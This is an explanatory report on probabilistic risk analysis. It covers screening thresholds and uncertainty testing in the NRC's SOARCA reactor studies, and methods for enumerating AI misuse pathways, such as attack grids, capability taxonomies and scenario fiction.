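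A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as reactors become safer. Westinghouse (2026), a reactor manufacturer, gives an example with a total core damage frequency of 2.2 in a million a year. The largest entry, for earthquakes, is 0.9 in a million, so every entry would fall below SOARCA's main threshold. Westinghouse instead proposes screening out rare hazards that fall below about 1 per cent of the plant's total, or 2 in 100 million in this example.

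### Could the thresholds hide the worst accidents?

In May 2012 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards called SOARCA "a major step forward" in realistic analysis of "selected accident sequences". But Scott Portzline of Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, had told a public meeting that February that the NRC had not made clear how few scenarios it had simulated. Portzline (2012), in *NRC's Public Meeting on the SOARCA Draft Report at Peach Bottom*, also argued that the study left out many aspects of accidents that would severely alter its conclusions. A more specific objection to a threshold based on frequency is that a very rare accident can dominate the risk if it does enough harm, as scenario E did in the invented list.

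The NRC defends its threshold in *Frequently Asked Questions About State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA)*. It argues that the threshold focuses effort on accidents more likely to contribute to public risk, and says the team also considered some rarer accidents with potentially worse consequences. The NRC calls probability estimates for extremely unlikely events "highly suspect" because there is no experience to check them against. It also says the threshold represents a risk a hundred times smaller than the agency's safety goal.

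SOARCA's results for Surry give the first argument some support. The table shows the risk to an average person living within ten miles if the operators do not use the emergency equipment that the NRC required after the September 2001 attacks. Because of rounding, the first two columns do not multiply exactly to the third.

| Scenario at Surry | Events per million reactor-years | Chance of a fatal cancer if it happens | Yearly risk of a fatal cancer |
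|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term blackout | 20 | 5 in 100,000 | 7 in 10 billion |
| Short-term blackout | 2 | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Short-term blackout with burst tube | 0.4 | 30 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Burst low-pressure pipe | 0.03 | 30 in 100,000 | 0.09 in 10 billion |

If it happens, the burst pipe is six times as dangerous to this person as the long-term blackout, but it is so rare that it contributes only about one-eightieth as much risk. A bypass accident just below the threshold of one in ten million could match the long-term blackout only if it gave each person nearby a 0.7 per cent chance of a fatal cancer, more than 20 times the highest figure in the table. By this measure, the lower threshold probably excluded little risk, at least among accidents like those in the study. But SOARCA counted only deaths, and an accident that contaminated a large area after everyone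 had left could rank much higher by economic damage.

The argument about suspect probabilities is less convincing, because the team used the same kind of estimate to decide what to leave out. If nobody can check a figure of 3 in 100 million, the team can't be sure that the true frequency is below one in ten million, which is only about three times higher. The comparison with the safety goal is also incomplete, because the threshold applies to one scenario at a time, and a hundred scenarios just below it would together reach the goal. Grouping makes this unlikely, but ruling it out requires adding up the frequencies of all the discarded scenarios.

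SOARCA's largest omissions came from its scope, not its thresholds. It excluded accidents in spent fuel pools, accidents during shutdown, deliberate attacks, and accidents at several reactors at once. The last exclusion followed from the NRC's policy of measuring risk per reactor. Suppose two reactors on one site each suffer core damage once in a million years. The frequency per reactor is the same whether they fail separately or together, but if they always fail together, every accident releases material from both. In March 2011, as the study neared completion, an earthquake and tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The NRC thought including such accidents would not substantially change SOARCA's findings about the risk to an individual, but acknowledged that only an explicit analysis could confirm this.

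SOARCA also left out earthquakes strong enough to break open the containment and damage the core directly. At Surry, the team estimated that shaking of 0.75 g, or three-quarters of the acceleration due to gravity, would occur once every one million to ten million years. Such shaking might cause the ground under the buildings to sink by four to eight inches. The team did not assess how this would affect the pipes that enter the containment, because it considered the effects too uncertain to estimate realistically. If an earthquake of this size would cause early containment failure, it is frequent enough to meet the threshold for that type of failure.

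## How is a risk ranking tested against its assumptions?

The NRC called very small accident frequencies suspect, but it had to rank accidents by them anyway. An analyst who has to use doubtful numbers can at least find out how much the answer depends on them. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) distinguish uncertainty analysis, which estimates the range of plausible results, from sensitivity analysis, in their narrower sense of the term, which estimates how much of that range comes from each input. An uncertainty analysis might show that an activity could cause from 5 to 200 deaths a year. A sensitivity analysis might then show that most of this range comes from a single frequency, which would be worth researching.

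A ranking needs a further check, because changing some inputs changes every result but leaves the results in the same order. If radiation were twice as deadly as the analyst assumed, the expected cancer deaths from every reactor accident would roughly double, and the ranking would stay the same.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The simplest test is to change one input, keep the others at their best estimates and recalculate the ranking. In the invented list of five scenarios, where C and E tied for first, dividing E's frequency by three puts it third, behind C and D. Multiplying E's frequency by three gives it 30 expected deaths a year and puts it clearly first.

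The same changes to C would move it between the same places in the ranking, so the test needs a plausible range for each input. Records from many similar sites might narrow the range for C, but a threefold error would be small for an event as rare as E.

One-at-a-time tests are easy to interpret, because any change in the result must come from the input that moved. If the analyst moves the input across its whole range, the test can also reveal a threshold beyond which the result suddenly jumps, as *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) points out. But the tests miss interactions, in which changing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of changing each alone. In this invented accident, people die only if the filters fail and the residents have not left:

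| Deaths | Residents evacuated | Residents at home |
|---|---|---|
| Filters work | 0 | 0 |
| Filters fail | 0 | 400 |

Suppose the analyst's best estimate is that the filters work and the residents leave. Changing either assumption alone still gives no deaths, so if the analyst tests them one at a time, they would conclude that neither matters, even though changing both gives the 400 deaths.

Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to show how much can be missed by tests that change one input at a time. If each input is one dimension of a cube, with the best estimates at the centre, these tests can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. Every tested point therefore lies within the sphere that just touches the faces. With three inputs, the sphere fills about half the cube. With ten, it fills about 0.25 per cent of the ten-dimensional equivalent, and the combinations outside it go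 untested.

That percentage measures how much the analyst has left untested, and the error in the result may be much smaller. If the model is linear, meaning that each input adds its own fixed effect, testing one input at a time is enough. Risk models are seldom linear because they multiply probabilities. One-at-a-time tests still work fairly well for a simple product such as the source term formula for nuclear waste, where halving the leak path factor halves the release whatever the other factors are, but they miss the extremes. If all four factors could be ten times higher than estimated, the release could be 10,000 times higher, but changing one factor at a time would show at most a tenfold increase.

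Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from many disciplines and found that many relied on one-at-a-time tests. They suggest this is partly because modellers are comfortable near their best estimates and because a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once. Some modellers may also prefer not to know how uncertain their results are, because an honest test can produce a range too wide to support any decision. Whoever commissioned a cost-benefit study may not welcome results that range from large losses to large gains, and modellers may be tempted to narrow the input ranges until the result looks useful.

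### Varying every input together

The usual alternative is a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, then repeatedly draws a random value for every input and runs the model, hundreds or thousands of times. The uncertainty analysis describes the spread of the results. The same runs can also be used for sensitivity analysis, and rank correlation is one of the simplest methods.

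For each input, the analyst ranks the runs from lowest to highest by the value of the input, and again by the result. If *d* is the difference between a run's two ranks and there are *n* runs without ties, the correlation is:

```
rank correlation = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² - 1))
```

Suppose five runs rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by the input and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by the result. The squared differences add to 4, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A value of 1 means the result always rises with the input, and −1 means it always falls. Using ranks prevents a few enormous results from dominating the calculation.

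A *partial* rank correlation also removes the influence of the other inputs. Argonne National Laboratory's *Sensitivity Analysis Results* lists these correlations for people living on contaminated soil. For americium-243 in a small, thin patch of soil, the most strongly correlated input concerned radiation reaching people directly from the ground. For a patch a hundred times larger and more than ten times as thick, the strongest was the uptake of americium by plants that people eat. A list of leading inputs is therefore valid only for the case the analyst tested.

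Rank correlation also fails when a result rises and then falls as the input increases. The rise and the fall can cancel out and leave a correlation near zero, even if the input completely determines the result.

Variance-based methods avoid this problem. Variance is the average squared distance of the results from their mean, and these methods divide it among the inputs. The first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the share that one input accounts for by itself:

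```
S_i = V[ E(y | x_i) ] / V(y)
```

Here *y* is the result, *x_i* is the input, and E(y | x_i) is the average result when that input has a given value and all the others vary. To get the index, the analyst finds this average for each possible value of the input, calculates the variance of the averages, and divides it by the total variance. Saltelli and colleagues explain that the index is the fraction by which the total variance would be expected to fall if the analyst could fix that input.

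Suppose the filters in the invented accident have an even chance of failing, and the residents independently have an even chance of still being at home. The four combinations are equally likely, so the average is 100 deaths and the variance is (3 × 100² + 300²)/4, or 30,000. The average is zero deaths if the filters work and 200 if they fail. The variance of these two averages is 10,000, so the filters have an index of one third. By symmetry, the evacuation also has an index of one third. The remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction.

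A second index, the total effect, credits an input with every interaction it takes part in:

```
T_i = E[ V(y | all inputs except x_i) ] / V(y)
```

To calculate the total effect of the filters, the analyst fixes the evacuation and measures how much variance remains. None remains if the residents have left, and 40,000 remains if they are at home. The average is 20,000, which gives a total effect of two thirds. The total effects of the filters and the evacuation add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between them.

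An input with a high first-order index is worth researching, because learning its value would make the result less uncertain. Before treating an input as a constant, the analyst should check that its *total* effect is close to zero, because an input with no effect of its own may still matter in combination with others.

Variance-based methods have limits too. *Sensitivity analysis of a galaxy formation model* (2019) notes that they assume the result is a single number. They were safe to use on that model because all its inputs could vary independently, but in a risk model the same careless packer or earthquake may affect several inputs. The methods also need many runs, so analysts often fit a simpler model to the results and test that instead. And the indices depend on the ranges the analyst supplies, so an overconfident expert who gives too narrow a range for an input will make that input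 look unimportant.

### Three importance measures

Sobol indices measure how much each input adds to the analyst's uncertainty about the result. A plant manager may instead want to know which pump deserves the most maintenance. For this, analysts use importance measures, which show how much one event or component affects total risk.

Suppose a cooling system fails if an old pump and a new pump both fail, or if a shared valve fails. In this invented example, the old pump fails with probability *p* = 0.1, the new pump with *q* = 0.01 and the valve with *r* = 0.002. If the failures are independent, the risk is very nearly:

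```
R = pq + r = 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003
```

The first measure, Fussell-Vesely importance, is the share of the risk that involves a given component. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance Measure*, a page from a software manual, defines it as the probability that any minimal cut set containing the component occurs, divided by the probability of the unwanted outcome. In simple cases such as this one, it equals the share of risk that would disappear if the component never failed. Risk achievement worth is the number of times higher the risk would be if the component had certainly failed. Birnbaum importance is the difference in risk between the component having failed and working. If R(1) is the risk when the component has failed and R(0) the risk when it works:

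```
Fussell-Vesely         = (R - R(0)) / R
risk achievement worth = R(1) / R
Birnbaum               = R(1) - R(0)
```

| | Old pump (*p*) | New pump (*q*) | Valve (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Fussell-Vesely | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Risk achievement worth | 4 | 34 | 334 |
| Birnbaum | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

The pumps have the same Fussell-Vesely importance because they contribute to risk only by failing together, so making either one perfect would remove a third of the risk. But the plant relies more on the new pump. If the old pump is out of service, the risk is 0.01 + 0.002, or four times normal. If the new one is out, the risk is 0.1 + 0.002, or 34 times normal, because only the unreliable old pump remains.

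A report prepared for the NRC recommends risk achievement worth for deciding which features most need to stay reliable. For choosing improvements, it uses risk reduction worth, R / R(0), which is 1.5 for either pump and 3 for the valve. PTC's *Reliability Importance Analysis* recommends Birnbaum importance when the same effort would reduce any component's failure probability by the same amount. For example, taking 0.005 off the new pump's failure probability would reduce the risk ten times as much as taking 0.005 off the old pump's.

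Analysts therefore have to match the measure to the decision. They also have to state its formula, because Rausand warns in *System Reliability Theory* that the literature does not always define these measures consistently. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that some plants classed a component as highly significant if it had a Fussell-Vesely value above 0.1, a risk achievement worth above 100, or both a Fussell-Vesely value above 0.005 and a risk achievement worth above 2. Other plants used different thresholds, and nobody knew how these choices related to the actual frequency of core damage.

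The committee also warned that components may be important as a group even if each looks unimportant alone. In the invented system, if poor maintenance disabled both pumps, the risk would be 334 times normal, compared with 4 times for losing one pump alone and 34 times for losing the other. A manager deciding whether to relax maintenance on all pumps would need the figure for the group.

Importance also depends on what else the study covers. Suppose the original study omitted fires, and including them adds 0.027 to the risk, bringing the total to 0.03. The old pump's Fussell-Vesely importance falls from one third to one thirtieth, and its risk achievement worth falls from 4 to 1.3. The pump is no longer highly significant under the thresholds above, although it hasn't changed. Its Birnbaum importance stays at 0.01, because fires add the same amount to R(1) and R(0).

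### The probability of ranking first

The analyst can draw a frequency for each scenario from its range, rank the scenarios, repeat this many times and report how often each one comes first. This shows how close the scenarios are, which a single ranking does not.

Suppose the frequencies of A, B and C could be anywhere from half to twice their best estimates. The frequency of D could be off by up to a factor of three in either direction, and that of E by up to a factor of ten. The frequencies vary independently, and each is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so E is as likely to be below its best estimate as above it. As before, the ranges are invented.

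| Scenario | Range of expected deaths per year | Average over the range | Probability of ranking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| B | 1 to 4 | 2.2 | 0% |
| C | 5 to 20 | 10.8 | 42% |
| D | 1.7 to 15 | 6.1 | 10% |
| E | 1 to 100 | 21.5 | 48% |

E now has twice the average of C, because its highest values raise the average far more than its lowest values reduce it. But E ranks first in only 48 per cent of the draws, and in a third of them it falls behind both C and D. The table shows this uncertainty, which a list with E at the top would hide. It also shows that E could cause 100 expected deaths a year, five times the maximum for C, which the 48 per cent alone would hide.

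In each run, the analyst has to use a single value for each shared input. If the same estimate of evacuation speed affects both C and E, drawing a separate value for each would create differences that could not exist and make the ranking look less stable than it is. The same applies to models of AI misuse where a single capability could help an attacker at several steps.

### Testing the blackout at Peach Bottom

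The SOARCA studies of Surry and Peach Bottom used best estimates for almost every input except the weather. Sandia National Laboratories, which did much of the work for the NRC, then tested in depth the result for a long-term station blackout at Peach Bottom in which the extra emergency equipment is not used. Mattie, Gauntt and colleagues (2016) describe this test in *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses Project* as the NRC's first integrated analysis of the uncertainties in both the accident and its effects on the public.

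The team chose 21 uncertain inputs for the model of the accident inside the plant, and another 350 in 20 groups, such as how fast particles settle and how people evacuate, for the model of what happens outside. It attempted 900 Monte Carlo runs of the accident model, of which 865 finished and 35 stopped because of numerical problems. The team then ran each of the 865 releases through the second model with its own set of inputs and 984 weather samples, and averaged the results over the weather.

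The next table shows the chance that an average resident would die of cancer if the accident happened, expressed as deaths per 100,000 people.

| | Within 10 miles | Within 50 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 3 | 2 |
| Median | 10 | 7 |
| Mean | 20 | 10 |
| 95th percentile | 40 | 30 |
| Base case, using best estimates | 9 | 3 |

The base case is close to the median within ten miles, but within fifty miles it is less than half the median and under a third of the mean. Most of the runs also released more iodine and caesium than SOARCA had calculated. Best estimates that were each reasonable had together produced a result in the lower part of the range.

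The main reason was a relief valve that repeatedly opens and closes to control pressure in the reactor. SOARCA had assumed the valve would stick open early, which usually leads to a smaller release. In many runs, the valve kept working until after the core was damaged, then stuck open from the heat. In some of those runs, a steam pipe also burst, which let radioactive material bypass the pool of water that would have trapped much of it.

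SOARCA's broader conclusion still held in the test. The 1982 study that SOARCA was meant to update implied a cancer risk within ten miles more than ten times the 95th percentile in the table.

### Which inputs mattered

The most influential inputs for cancer risk were how fast particles settle on the ground in dry weather, the failure rate of the relief valve, and a risk factor for cancer in organs that were not calculated separately. Together with three others, these inputs accounted for 25 to 75 per cent of the variance, depending on the statistical method. Settling speed matters because most of the long-term dose comes from contaminated ground, and it rains only about 7 per cent of the time at Peach Bottom.

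*SOARCA Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Long-Term Station Blackout Uncertainty Analysis* (Bixler, Osborn and colleagues, 2014) compared several statistical methods for attributing the variance within 50 miles to individual inputs. In each cell below, the first figure is the input's share by itself, and the second includes its interactions with other inputs.

| Input | Quadratic regression | Recursive partitioning | Adaptive splines |
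|---|---|---|---|
| Settling speed | 9%, 18% | 16%, 46% | 19%, 39% |
| Failure rate of the relief valve | 12%, 31% | 5%, 29% | 5%, 16% |
| Size of the hole melted in the containment liner | 4%, 8% | 5%, 28% | 2%, 0% |

Most of the second figures are at least twice the first, so one-at-a-time tests would have missed much of these inputs' effects. But the exact percentages are unreliable. The last cell implies that an input's total effect is smaller than its effect alone, which is impossible, and the methods give different answers about whether settling speed or the valve has the larger effect alone. The statistical models also left between 29 and 46 per cent of the variance unexplained. The results are good enough to identify a handful of leading inputs among hundreds, but not to put all of them in a definite order.

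Gauntt, Mattie and colleagues (2014), in an earlier conference paper with the same title, report that, to their surprise, the effect of caesium's chemical form depended on how long the valve kept working. Caesium hydroxide seemed likely to escape more easily than the alternative form, but in runs where the valve worked for a long time, the reactor became hot enough for more than half the caesium to bond permanently to its steel.

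Bixler and colleagues also measured how much each source of uncertainty widened the range of cancer risk, using the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th. Uncertainty about the release gave a ratio of about 8, and uncertainty about its effects outside the plant gave about 6. Together they gave about 14, much less than 8 × 6, because the worst values of both seldom occur in the same run. Weather alone gave 9 to 11, and all three together gave about 42. Research could narrow the first two uncertainties, but nobody can know in advance the weather on the day of an accident.

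The amount of caesium released varied by a ratio of 18, more than the cancer risk did. After a larger release, the authorities move more people away and keep them away for longer, which limits their dose. The ranges therefore depend partly on the government responding as the model assumes.

Deaths from acute radiation sickness were much rarer in the model. SOARCA's best estimate had been zero, and 87 per cent of the new runs also gave zero. In three of the 865 runs, however, the risk extended as far as ten miles. In the final version of that conference paper, Mattie, Bixler and colleagues (2014) reported that rank regression gave poor results for these early deaths. The method assumes that results consistently rise or fall with each input. They concluded that the relationship was not linear and relied on the other methods.

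### What these tests leave out

The analysis could not confirm that the long-term blackout was ranked correctly. It covered only one of SOARCA's seven scenarios and held the accident's frequency fixed at about 3 in a million per reactor-year. The short-term blackout at Peach Bottom was about a tenth as frequent, so it would have to be about ten times as harmful to contribute the same risk. To test the order of the two, analysts would need to run both with the same values for shared inputs, such as settling speed, and also vary their frequencies.

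Some probabilities in the analysis were also uncertain because there were few data on how often the relief valve sticks and how far it stays open when overheated. Mattie and colleagues had more confidence in the range of plausible outcomes than in the relative likelihood of outcomes within that range. An analyst could repeat the simulation with different distributions to see whether the leading inputs change, but more runs with the same distributions would not resolve this uncertainty.

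An input that the analyst holds constant gets no share of the variance, however important it is. SOARCA assumed that operators would open the relief valve by hand after one hour. The team had no formal study of how reliably they would do this, so it held the timing constant in the 865 runs and tested it separately. Gauntt and colleagues report that opening the valve after half an hour substantially increased the release of iodine and caesium, and that never opening it also increased both. They cautioned that these cases might be unrealistic, since trained operators would probably avoid letting the pressure fall too far. Still, the separate test showed that the timing was potentially important, which the main analysis could not have shown.

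Scenarios missing from the model are a harder problem, because they have no inputs to vary. The Peach Bottom analysis explicitly excluded this completeness uncertainty. Leaving out a scenario can even make a ranking look more reliable. In the invented example, E is the most uncertain scenario and might be the largest risk. If the analyst had never thought of it, the same simulation would put C first about 80 per cent of the time, instead of 42 per cent.

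Mattie and colleagues therefore urged caution about any risk calculated to be below one in ten million per reactor-year, partly because events outside the study could matter more. They estimated the average risk of early death within a mile of the plant boundary at about one in a trillion per reactor-year. An overlooked accident that added a risk of one in a billion would make the true risk about a thousand times higher than their estimate.

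## How can AI misuse pathways be enumerated?

A simulation can test how scenarios are ranked only after someone has identified them. Reactor analysts can start from the plant's design and ask how each part might fail. AI misuse has no equivalent design, because the attackers, their targets and most of their methods lie outside the AI system. Researchers have instead listed misuse pathways by combining categories of attack, tracing how a model's abilities could lead to harm, collecting published risks, and writing stories about hypothetical disasters.

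### Combining actors, targets and means

The most mechanical method is to describe attacks by a few aspects, list the options for each aspect, and combine the options. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use three aspects: the actor who attacks, the target that suffers the harm, and the vector, or type of attack. They recommend using established classifications so that other analysts can repeat the work.

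For cyberattacks, the actors come from a five-level scale by the research institute RAND, which runs from amateur hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets come from American and British government lists of critical infrastructure, such as healthcare, finance and transport. The list of vectors starts from an analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues of more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. These classifications give 560 combinations.

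A smaller, invented grid shows how the number grows:

| Aspect | Options |
|---|---|
| Actor (5) | lone individual, criminal group, terrorist group, company insider, state agency |
| Target (6) | members of the public, businesses, hospitals, energy and water supplies, banks, government bodies |
| Means (8) | fraud, propaganda, data theft, disruption of computer systems, conventional weapons, chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons |

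This grid has 5 × 6 × 8 = 240 combinations. The attacker's access to the AI model may also matter. An attacker might use a public service with its safeguards working, bypass those safeguards, run a downloaded model privately, or steal an unreleased model. Including these four kinds of access raises the total to 960 combinations, and adding another aspect with three options would raise it to 2,880.

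A computer can print such a list in a second, but Murray and colleagues found that estimating the numbers for a single risk model could take experts up to a month of part-time work. At a month each, studying 240 combinations one at a time would take 20 years, and studying 960 would take 80.

A combination such as "criminal group, hospital, disruption of computer systems" is also not yet a scenario, because it has no starting event, sequence of steps or amount of harm. Murray and colleagues add these by breaking the attack into steps until an expert could estimate each one. They warn against dividing it too finely, because a detailed model includes only the routes the analyst has listed, while an expert judging a whole stage can allow for others.

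Some models include a "leak" term to cover unlisted routes through a single step, much as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" entry covers whatever is missing from a whole list. Suppose an attacker can complete a step by either of two independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. If unlisted routes add an independent 5 per cent chance, the total rises to about 23 per cent. Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that they have not included every route.

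A grid is good at producing unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. An analyst who associates terrorists with explosives would also have to consider terrorists who commit fraud against banks. But a grid can't supply an option that its author left out, and this one leaves out attacks by two actors together, such as a state that hires a criminal group. If each aspect in the invented grid lacks just one important option, the full grid should have 6 × 7 × 9, or 378, combinations, and the analyst would have missed 138 of them, more than a third.

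### Cutting the grid down

Murray and colleagues first shorten their list by favouring attacks that have been common in the past and removing unrealistic combinations, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded defence targets. They then choose scenarios from the rest to cover three ways AI could help an attacker: improving the quality of attacks, allowing more of them, or making new kinds possible. They check their choices with cybersecurity experts.

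Ruling out one pair of actor and target in the invented grid removes 8 of the 240 combinations, or 32 of the 960. Such rules are easy to apply, but they usually depend on what each actor can do today. If AI gives amateurs the skills of professionals, a rule based on the amateurs' old skills will remove the pathways with the most uplift. A safer rule would be based on what the actor could do with the best model they are likely to obtain.

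Past attacks are a better guide to frequent crimes than to catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. Murray and colleagues include a few novel features in their scenarios but concede that their selection favours historically common attacks. Experts suggested to them that AI could produce attacks in which the actor, target and vector were all new, such as an AI agent using an AI-driven computer worm against autonomous vehicles.

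Murray and colleagues defend this by saying that they were looking only 12 months ahead, and that novel scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over that period. This argument is reasonable for everyday cybercrime but weaker for catastrophes, because one rare scenario can contribute as much expected harm as many common ones. They also say that their method probably underestimates risk when a few extreme events cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

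Every rule for shortening the grid can lose something important:

| Screening rule | What it could lose |
|---|---|
| Drop attacks without a precedent | Attacks that AI has only recently made possible |
| Drop attacks beyond the actor's ability | Actors whose abilities AI has raised |
| Drop attacks the actor has no motive for | Hired attackers, and people with unusual motives |
| Drop attacks with mild effects | Small harms that add up over millions of victims |
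| Drop attacks below a frequency cutoff | Rare attacks with extreme consequences |
| Drop attacks in which AI helps little | Attacks with a high baseline risk |
| Let one attack represent several similar ones | Differences in defences, and the frequency of the attacks it replaces |

Some of these losses are acceptable for certain decisions. A developer who wants to know how much risk a new model would add can ignore attacks in which AI helps little. A government deciding how to protect hospitals can't ignore them, because patients are in the same danger whether or not the attacker used AI.

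It is safer to screen the 240 combinations before dividing them among the four kinds of model access. If the analyst divides an attack first, each part can fall below a frequency cutoff that the whole attack would pass, as with the pipe rupture split into thousands of break points. Screening first also reduces the number of versions to consider, from 960 to 96 if 24 combinations pass.

An analyst who lets one attack represent others has to scale up the result, as with the enveloping accidents in the nuclear waste study. Murray and colleagues include this scaling in their procedure for setting thresholds. But they say their scenarios needed so much detail that they had to sacrifice breadth, and that they cannot yet estimate total risk.

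### Starting from the model or from the harm

An analyst can also begin with the AI system instead of the attacker. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, do this for accidents as well as misuse. They sort the aspects of a system and its surroundings into four categories:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning or using software tools.
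- Domain knowledge is what it knows about high-risk subjects, such as biology or computer security.
- Affordances are the conditions that let it act, such as internet access, computing resources or the ability to work at great speed.
- Impact domains are where the harm occurs: to individuals, to society or to the natural world.

Each category divides into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards. The upper levels are meant to provide broad coverage. The individual hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add others that suit the system they are studying.

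For each aspect, assessors carry out a "bottleneck analysis". They imagine that aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else constant, and ask what new harm becomes possible. For example, if a model became much better at persuasive conversation, a fraud that once required a large staff might require only one person. This analysis can reveal a threshold at which a modest improvement opens a new pathway, which a fixed list of attack types could easily miss.

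Assessors can then look at pairs of aspects, since a model's knowledge of computer security matters more if it also has access to important systems. The published taxonomy lists about 60 aspects, which makes roughly 1,800 pairs and 35,000 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues don't expect anyone to examine all the larger groups, and recommend working from known threats or ones assessors think up themselves.

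To turn an aspect into a pathway, assessors trace the steps forwards to a harm. They also work backwards from harms to possible causes, much as reactor analysts use event trees and fault trees. Here is an invented example of both:

```
FORWARDS (from the model)

persuasive conversation, on a very large scale
  -> criminals defraud many more people
  -> banks stop trusting customers' instructions
  -> businesses cannot make payments

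BACKWARDS (from the harm)

businesses cannot make payments, because
  |- banks do not trust customers' instructions, OR
  |- the payment system has stopped working
```

The backward trace leads to a failure of the payment system, which a hostile state could cause without committing any fraud. An analyst who worked only forwards from persuasive conversation would have missed this failure. The forward trace includes a knock-on effect that an analyst would not think of from the grid's entry for criminals defrauding the public.

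Wisakanto and colleagues list ways harm can spread, to help assessors find more of these effects. For example, small harms can accumulate, or many users of the same system can make the same mistake at once. The main gap for misuse is that none of the four categories lists types of attacker. Assessors have to add the attacker when they write the pathway, so a separate list of actors is useful.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws simpler maps for six risks, chosen mainly because researchers and AI companies often discuss them. Two involve deliberate misuse: cyberattacks, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The cyberattack map runs from the release of a capable model, through an attack, to harms such as damage to critical infrastructure. It also shows where safeguards could interrupt the sequence.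 Chin maps one example for each risk and does not claim to cover every way the risk could unfold.

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Intent | intentional or unintentional |
| Competency | the AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful |
| Entity | humans, AI or both cause the harm |
| Polarity | one agent, or several interacting |
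| Linearity | a direct chain of causes, or one with feedback and cascades |
| Reach | the harm stays with those involved, or spreads to outsiders |
| Order | a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect |

Chin uses the dimensions to match known risks with suitable safeguards, but an analyst could also use them to look for gaps. The dimensions allow 192 combinations, 96 of them intentional. Chin's two misuse risks have the same values on every dimension except entity, which is human for weapons and variable for cyberattacks. Both are direct effects that follow a linear chain, and changing those two values suggests a different kind of pathway, such as state propaganda that sets off a panic, which escalates into an unplanned war.

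The dimensions are less precise than they appear in the table. Chin classes both misuse risks as confined to those involved in the activity, although the victims of a chemical attack usually have no connection with the attacker or the AI developer. Another analyst could reasonably choose the opposite value. The dimensions are therefore useful as prompts, but the number of empty combinations is a poor measure of how much a list has missed.

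### Catalogues and stories

Analysts can check any of these lists against catalogues of published risks. One of the best known is the AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues released in 2024. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend it, along with incident records and lists of known cyberattack techniques, as a source of examples for the lower levels of their taxonomy. Checking whether the new list has a pathway for each catalogue entry takes little effort and can reveal risks that others have noticed but the analyst has missed.

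A catalogue can't include a risk that nobody has published, and an analyst still has to add an attacker, a target and a sequence of steps to a category such as fraud. The number of entries on a subject also doesn't show how important it is. Ten publications describing the same kind of fraud show that it is well known, but not that it is ten times as likely as a fraud described once, and the later ones may have copied the earlier ones.

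Fiction can describe pathways that are missing from the published record. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have been observed, those that have only been imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Their proposal, "dark speculation", is meant to move events from the third group to the second. A team of writers invents a detailed catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause. The organisers combine these estimates with evidence from real events, publish the story and the revised estimate of risk, and repeat the process with a new story.

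The proposal builds on an American precedent. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers have to estimate their losses from detailed hypothetical attacks. In the example that Carpenter and colleagues discuss, the government asked mainly for losses, not for the probability of the attack. The precedent therefore shows that insurers can estimate the losses from an imagined disaster, but not that they can estimate its probability.

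Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each catastrophe:

```
total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N
```

*N* is the random number of catastrophes in the period, and each *Z* is the random loss from one of them. To use the model, the analyst has to know the range of losses a catastrophe could cause, which requires some idea of what the catastrophe would be. A calculation based only on past losses would assign zero loss to an attack that has never happened. If underwriters instead gave it a 0.1 per cent chance each year and a loss of $500 billion, to use invented figures, it would add $500 million a year to the expected loss.

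The stories need causes as well as vivid details. Carpenter and colleagues recommend including an earlier decision that, made differently, would have prevented the disaster. Readers can then see where to intervene. They also conclude from their mathematical analysis that the writers and the underwriters should work independently. One practical reason is that someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing may come to think it more likely than it is.

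Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true exactly as written, which creates a problem for the underwriters. Suppose a type of attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening this year, and a story specifies one of 50 cities, one of 12 months and one of 4 methods, all equally likely. The chance of that exact attack is 1 in 240,000. Underwriters who gave this figure would be correct, but anyone who took it as the risk from that type of attack would underestimate the risk by a factor of 2,400. The organisers therefore have to say which details of a story could change without making it a different scenario. They also have to check that the stories don't overlap before adding up their probabilities.

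Misuse scenarios are also harder to publish, because a detailed account of a successful attack could help someone carry it out. The organisers could reduce this danger by publishing only the type of attack and the estimates, and restricting access to the full story.

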